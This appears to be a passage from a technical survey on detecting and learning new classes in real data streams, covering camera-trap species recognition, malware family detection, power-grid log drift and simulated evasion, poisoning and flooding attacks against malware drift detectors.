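True labels also improve the score itself. In an experiment by Doorenbos and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 class was known and the other nine were unseen. Their detector's average AUROC rose from 0.876 with no unseen examples to 0.918 with five confirmed ones, even though five examples can't cover nine classes, and to 0.927 with ten. An older method that also compares distances to the known and unseen examples reached 0.847 with five unseen examples, below the 0.860 of a plain Mahalanobis detector with none. The newer detector avoids this by giving the unseen examples less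 weight when there are too few to estimate reliably how they vary.

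## Evidence from real data streams

Most experiments so far used benchmark collections, with the inputs shuffled into a stream and the labels taken from the dataset. A few studies have used data that arrived over time. In a field test, a system processes unlabelled inputs, and people check its output or provide labels when it requests them. In a replay, researchers feed dated records to a system in their original order. A replay preserves the real mix of common and rare classes, but its labels already exist, so they never arrive late.

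### Gorongosa in the field

A field test used 623,333 later photographs from Gorongosa, taken by 60 cameras spread over 300 square kilometres. None had been labelled when the system sorted them. The system kept its predictions for 78.7% of the photographs and flagged the rest.

Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 accepted answers and agreed with 88.6% of them. If that rate holds for the whole batch, about 56,000 of the roughly 490,000 accepted photographs have a wrong label. A check of this size measures overall accuracy well but is very unlikely to find rare new species. Five of the accepted photographs are known to show wild dogs or leopards, and a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. There may be others that nobody noticed, since the batch had no labels to begin with.

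Miao and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images. At that rate, labelling the flagged photographs would take about 27 days, and labelling the whole batch about 125. The time saved is probably less than this suggests, because flagged photographs tend to be the dark, blurred or partly hidden ones that take longest to identify.

The field test covered detection but not learning. The team explains how the new labels could update the network but reports no update on this batch, so the test doesn't show how well the system would have recognised wild dogs afterwards. Their earlier test did include an update, but they split the photographs at random into two "periods", so both contained the same seasons and conditions. This is easier than learning from one year's photographs and working on the next year's.

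The earlier test also shows how much a detection rate can depend on the choice of unseen classes. The team had tuned the network to flag 14 rare categories, and it flagged 90.1% of further photographs from them. It flagged 75.7% of photographs from 15 new categories not used in the tuning.

### Thirty cameras and an AI labeller

A more recent replay includes the whole loop, with another AI system as the labeller. *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) describes a system for remote cameras with little power and a slow connection. A small classifier runs on the camera, and a second output of the same network estimates whether the animal is outside the classifier's current list of species. If so, the camera sends the photograph to GPT-5, a large vision-language model, which names the species.

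Scout can learn a new species from a single label. It downloads up to 250 photographs of the species from iNaturalist, a public collection of wildlife observations, cuts out the animals and pastes them onto empty scenes from the same camera. It then retrains the classifier on these composite images. In one example, the camera recognised a new species by itself six hours after GPT-5 had named it. PLDA would have needed 30 labelled photographs from the stream before accepting the species as known. Scout's method works only for classes that already have many labelled pictures elsewhere, which is true of most large mammals but not of a new kind of malware.

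The team replayed photographs from 30 cameras, ten in each of three regions. In the main test, the classifier started with the ten most common species in each region. The shares of new species in the table are rough estimates calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Serengeti | Nkhotakota (Malawi) | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs showing a new species | about 7% | about 10% | about 2% |
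| Scout's accuracy on the initial species | 78.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Scout's accuracy on new species | 55.5% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5's accuracy on the initial species, given every photograph | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5's accuracy on new species, given every photograph | 65.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |

Six comparison systems with fixed lists scored 0% on the new species, so Scout did learn something useful. Much of its remaining error comes from the labeller, GPT-5. It was right about the initial species almost nine times out of ten but wrong about more than a third of the photographs of new species, which matter most for label requests. If GPT-5 names a real but absent species, Scout will download pictures of that species and add it to the list. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, because the downloaded pictures match the wrong name.

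The detector also misses rare species. In New Hampshire, the species that Scout discovered appeared 20 times on average, while those it missed appeared only three times. The detector has only three chances to flag a species that appears three times, and even if it succeeds, few later photographs remain where knowing the species could help.

Rastikerdar and colleagues assess the burden of requests mainly by how much energy the camera uses. Scout used 59% to 71% less energy than a camera that sent every photograph to GPT-5. They point out that a replay leaves out lost connections and broken hardware, and that the fees for a model like GPT-5 could limit long deployments.

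An alternative to learning new species is to start with a list that includes nearly all of them, but a listed species can still be hard to recognise at an unfamiliar site. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, scored 93.7% in the Serengeti, where it had been trained, but only 69.2% in Nkhotakota, although its list included every species in the test. On the species there that were new to Scout, SpeciesNet scored 44.0% and Scout scored 59.1%.

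### Updates that make the model worse

Updating a model can make it worse even when the new labels are correct. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* replays photographs from 546 cameras, each with at least six months of data. It divides each camera's record into periods of about 30 days, trains a model on the labelled photographs from all periods so far, and tests it on the next one. The main tests assume that the species list is known and exclude species with fewer than ten photographs in a period, so they measure the effect of updating, not the detection of new species.

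The starting point was BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on a very large collection of biological images. These are the average accuracies on 20 of the cameras, with every species counting equally:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without training at the site | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on all labels so far | 53.2% |
| Retraining with two safeguards | 82.2% |
| The same safeguards, trained on all periods including future ones | 90.4% |

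Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy by more than 22 points even though it used every old label, so the drop didn't come from discarding old data. The researchers attribute it to uneven numbers of photographs per species and to changes between periods. At a typical camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the images, and the mix of species and the background change with the seasons. The safeguards were a loss function that compensates for rare species and a training method that changes only a small part of the network.

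It is also hard to know when to update. The researchers collected equal numbers of cases in which an update would help on the next period and in which it would hurt. Updating in the harmful cases reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%, while skipping the update in the helpful cases meant 64.6% instead of 89.6%. Updating when the new photographs looked unfamiliar, judged by the average softmax score or distance from the class means, was the right decision only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. A score that helps to decide which photographs to label may therefore not help to decide whether to retrain.

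### New malware families

Security analysts sort malicious programs into families, whose members usually share code or behaviour. New families appear all the time, and existing ones change. CADE, a detector published in 2021, looks for programs that fit none of the known families. It trains a network to place members of the same family close together and different families far apart. For each family $i$, it then compares a program's distance from the family's mean, $d_i(x)$, with the typical distance:

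$$A_i(x) = \frac{|d_i(x) - \tilde d_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

Here $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of the family's training examples, and $\text{MAD}_i$ measures how much their distances usually differ from that median. Suppose the median is 2 and a new program is at distance 5. The program scores 6, which is very unusual, if the family is compact and has a MAD of 0.5, but only 1.5 if the family is varied and has a MAD of 2. CADE flags a program if its score is too high for every known family. It then ranks the flagged programs by distance from the nearest mean, so an analyst can start with the strangest.

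CADE's developers tested it on 20,613 Windows malware samples collected by the security company Blue Hexagon between August 2019 and February 2020. The company's analysts had already named the malware families, so the test was a replay of past data, not a live deployment. The developers trained CADE on samples up to 10 January 2020 and tested it on samples from the following month.

With five known families, CADE detected samples from 161 of 165 unseen families, and 96% of the samples an analyst would have inspected came from unseen families. With 15 known families, it detected samples from 140 of 155 unseen families. It caught 80% of all unseen samples in that setting, and 95% of those inspected were unseen. Most false alarms were new variants of known families, some of which had changed so much that they looked less like the known samples than members of new families did.

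These results are much better than those on birds or cars, but the test was favourable in one way. The developers trained CADE on only the largest families and tested it on all of them. Many of the "unseen" families were therefore old ones that the company could already name, and unseen samples were far more common than they would be for an operator who used the full list of known families. The test also ended with detection, so CADE never learned any of the new families.

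A separate experiment did include retraining, though only to distinguish malicious apps from harmless ones. A classifier trained on an older Android collection had an F-score of 0.70 on a newer one. Adding 150 labelled apps chosen by CADE raised it to 0.92, while 150 chosen by an earlier detector, Transcend, raised it only to 0.74. CADE's developers split the newer collection at random, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

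### Longer replays with fewer recent samples

Later systems still rank samples, consult an analyst and retrain. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes one that also trains the detector on the behaviours each program shows, because different families often share some of them. *SEED* (2026) describes another that looks for samples whose class is uncertain, instead of relying on distance alone.

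The replays have also become longer. One of the collections used to test *CITADEL* (2025) contains about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, of which 369,906 are malicious and belong to 1,380 families.

A dataset that covers a long period can still contain little recent data. *HYDRA* (2026) reports an F-score of 95.83% on apps from 2022 to 2025 with a budget of 400 labels. Its data include 7,607 malicious apps from 2022 and 2,086 from 2023, but only 171 from 2024 and 21 from 2025, so the result is mostly about malware that was already several years old. Even to get this many samples, the researchers had to relax their definition of malware from 15 positive antivirus results to four. Because the labels come from antivirus software, the replay leaves out the time a human analyst would take and the mistakes they would make.

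### Eighteen weeks of power-grid logs

OWAD, a related system, had an early test in which people actually supplied the labels. It works alongside a detector that has only one known class, "normal", and flags everything else as a possible attack. The problem is that normal behaviour changes. OWAD detects the change, selects examples for an operator to label and updates the detector.

Its developers worked with a company that helps to run China's power grid. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022, and analysts at the company judged the alerts. The developers report results for three devices:

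| Device | False alarms in week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 without an update | Week 18 after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update needed |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The causes were ordinary. The number of users on device B had changed greatly, and a system update on device C had altered the order in which its services started. Labelling some 200 log entries on one device took only about half an hour. A single model update still worked well nine weeks later. There is no comparable evidence from Gorongosa.

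But the test measured only false alarms. Nobody knew which log entries, if any, came from real attacks, so the developers couldn't measure how many attacks the updated detector missed. A detector that accepted everything would have had no false alarms. OWAD also learned a new version of "normal" rather than a new named class.

So none of these tests followed a single deployed system as it flagged a new class, asked a person to name it, learned the class and later recognised it. Scout comes closest for named classes, but its test used a replayed stream and an AI labeller.

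### Inputs made to look familiar

Malware writers, unlike wild animals, can adapt to the classifier. To get past a system like CADE, a malicious program has to be classified as harmless and also look ordinary enough that no analyst inspects it.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, simulated such attacks on timestamped samples. In their Windows test, the defender trained on programs up to September 2019. An analyst could then inspect the 500 least familiar of 6,212 programs from November, or about 8%. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could add material to a program but not remove any, because removals might break it.

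The attack worked against the classifier alone 78% of the time with small changes and 100% with large ones. When CADE was also used, larger changes could make the attack less successful. They pushed the program further into the classifier's "harmless" region, but they also made it unlike anything in the training data, so it moved up the analyst's list.

Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend, was easier to fool in this way. It treats a program as familiar if it lies far from the boundary between harmless and malicious programs. As in the earlier two-class example, a point can be far from the boundary because it is far from all known examples, so a heavily altered program can look like a typical harmless one. The attack succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the ordinary classifier's features than when it used those of a network like CADE's. Measuring distance from known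 examples therefore gives some protection that relying on the classifier's confidence does not.

### Inputs that corrupt later updates

An attacker can also exploit a system that learns from its stream by submitting harmless programs that all contain the same unusual pattern. The detector flags them as unfamiliar, an analyst correctly labels them harmless, and they enter the next round of training. The retrained classifier may then associate the pattern with harmless programs and accept malware that contains it. Checking the labels won't reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

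Yang and colleagues also simulated this. In their Android test, a small change to malicious apps got 72% of them past the classifier without any poisoning. After 4,000 poisoned apps had entered the training data, making up roughly 5% of it, the same change worked for 88%. Large changes worked almost every time even without poisoning, so poisoning added very little.

Adding more poison could also work against the attacker. CADE's network must reconstruct each training example from a short summary, so it has to keep the poisoned programs distinguishable from one another. In a small version of the network, this pushed programs with the pattern away from the harmless ones. As the number of poisoned Windows programs rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance of altered malware from the centre of the harmless class rose from 1.15 to 2.33. In a larger network, which had more room, the distance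 fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so an operator can't count on this effect as a defence.

The simulation was harsh on the defender in one respect, because the attacker supplied every program added to the training data. It also tested the detectors with no additional defence. An operator could repeat the test from *Learn to Adapt (2022)* before deployment by injecting increasing numbers of poisoned samples and recording how far the detector's accuracy drops.

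The update method affects how much an attacker can change. PLDA never moves the means of its original classes, so poisoned examples of those classes have no effect. A new class is more vulnerable because its mean depends on only a few examples, some of which an attacker can supply.

### Floods of odd inputs

An attacker can also exhaust the people who label data for the model, instead of attacking the model itself. Yang and colleagues didn't simulate this, so the following figures are calculated rather than measured.

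If an analyst inspects only the 500 least familiar programs, an attacker can keep all real malware off the list by submitting 500 harmless but extremely odd programs. Choosing at random from all flagged programs is harder to block. If 100 flagged programs are malicious and 1,900 are decoys, a random sample of 500 would include about 25 malicious ones. CADE's developers suggest grouping similar programs and inspecting a few from each group. Grouping would deal quickly with 1,900 near-copies, but not with decoys that all differ from one another.

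A flood can also cause a system that adjusts its own threshold to accept too many genuine unseen inputs. FSAT limits the average false acceptance rate over all unseen inputs. With 1,000 genuine unseen inputs and a limit of 5%, it may accept up to 50 of them. If an attacker adds 4,000 decoys so odd that the system always flags them, the limit rises to 250 acceptances. All 250 would be genuine unseen inputs, so the rate for those rises to 25% while the average still meets the limit. Calculating the rate separately for each sender would reveal the problem, unless the attacker can pose as many different senders.
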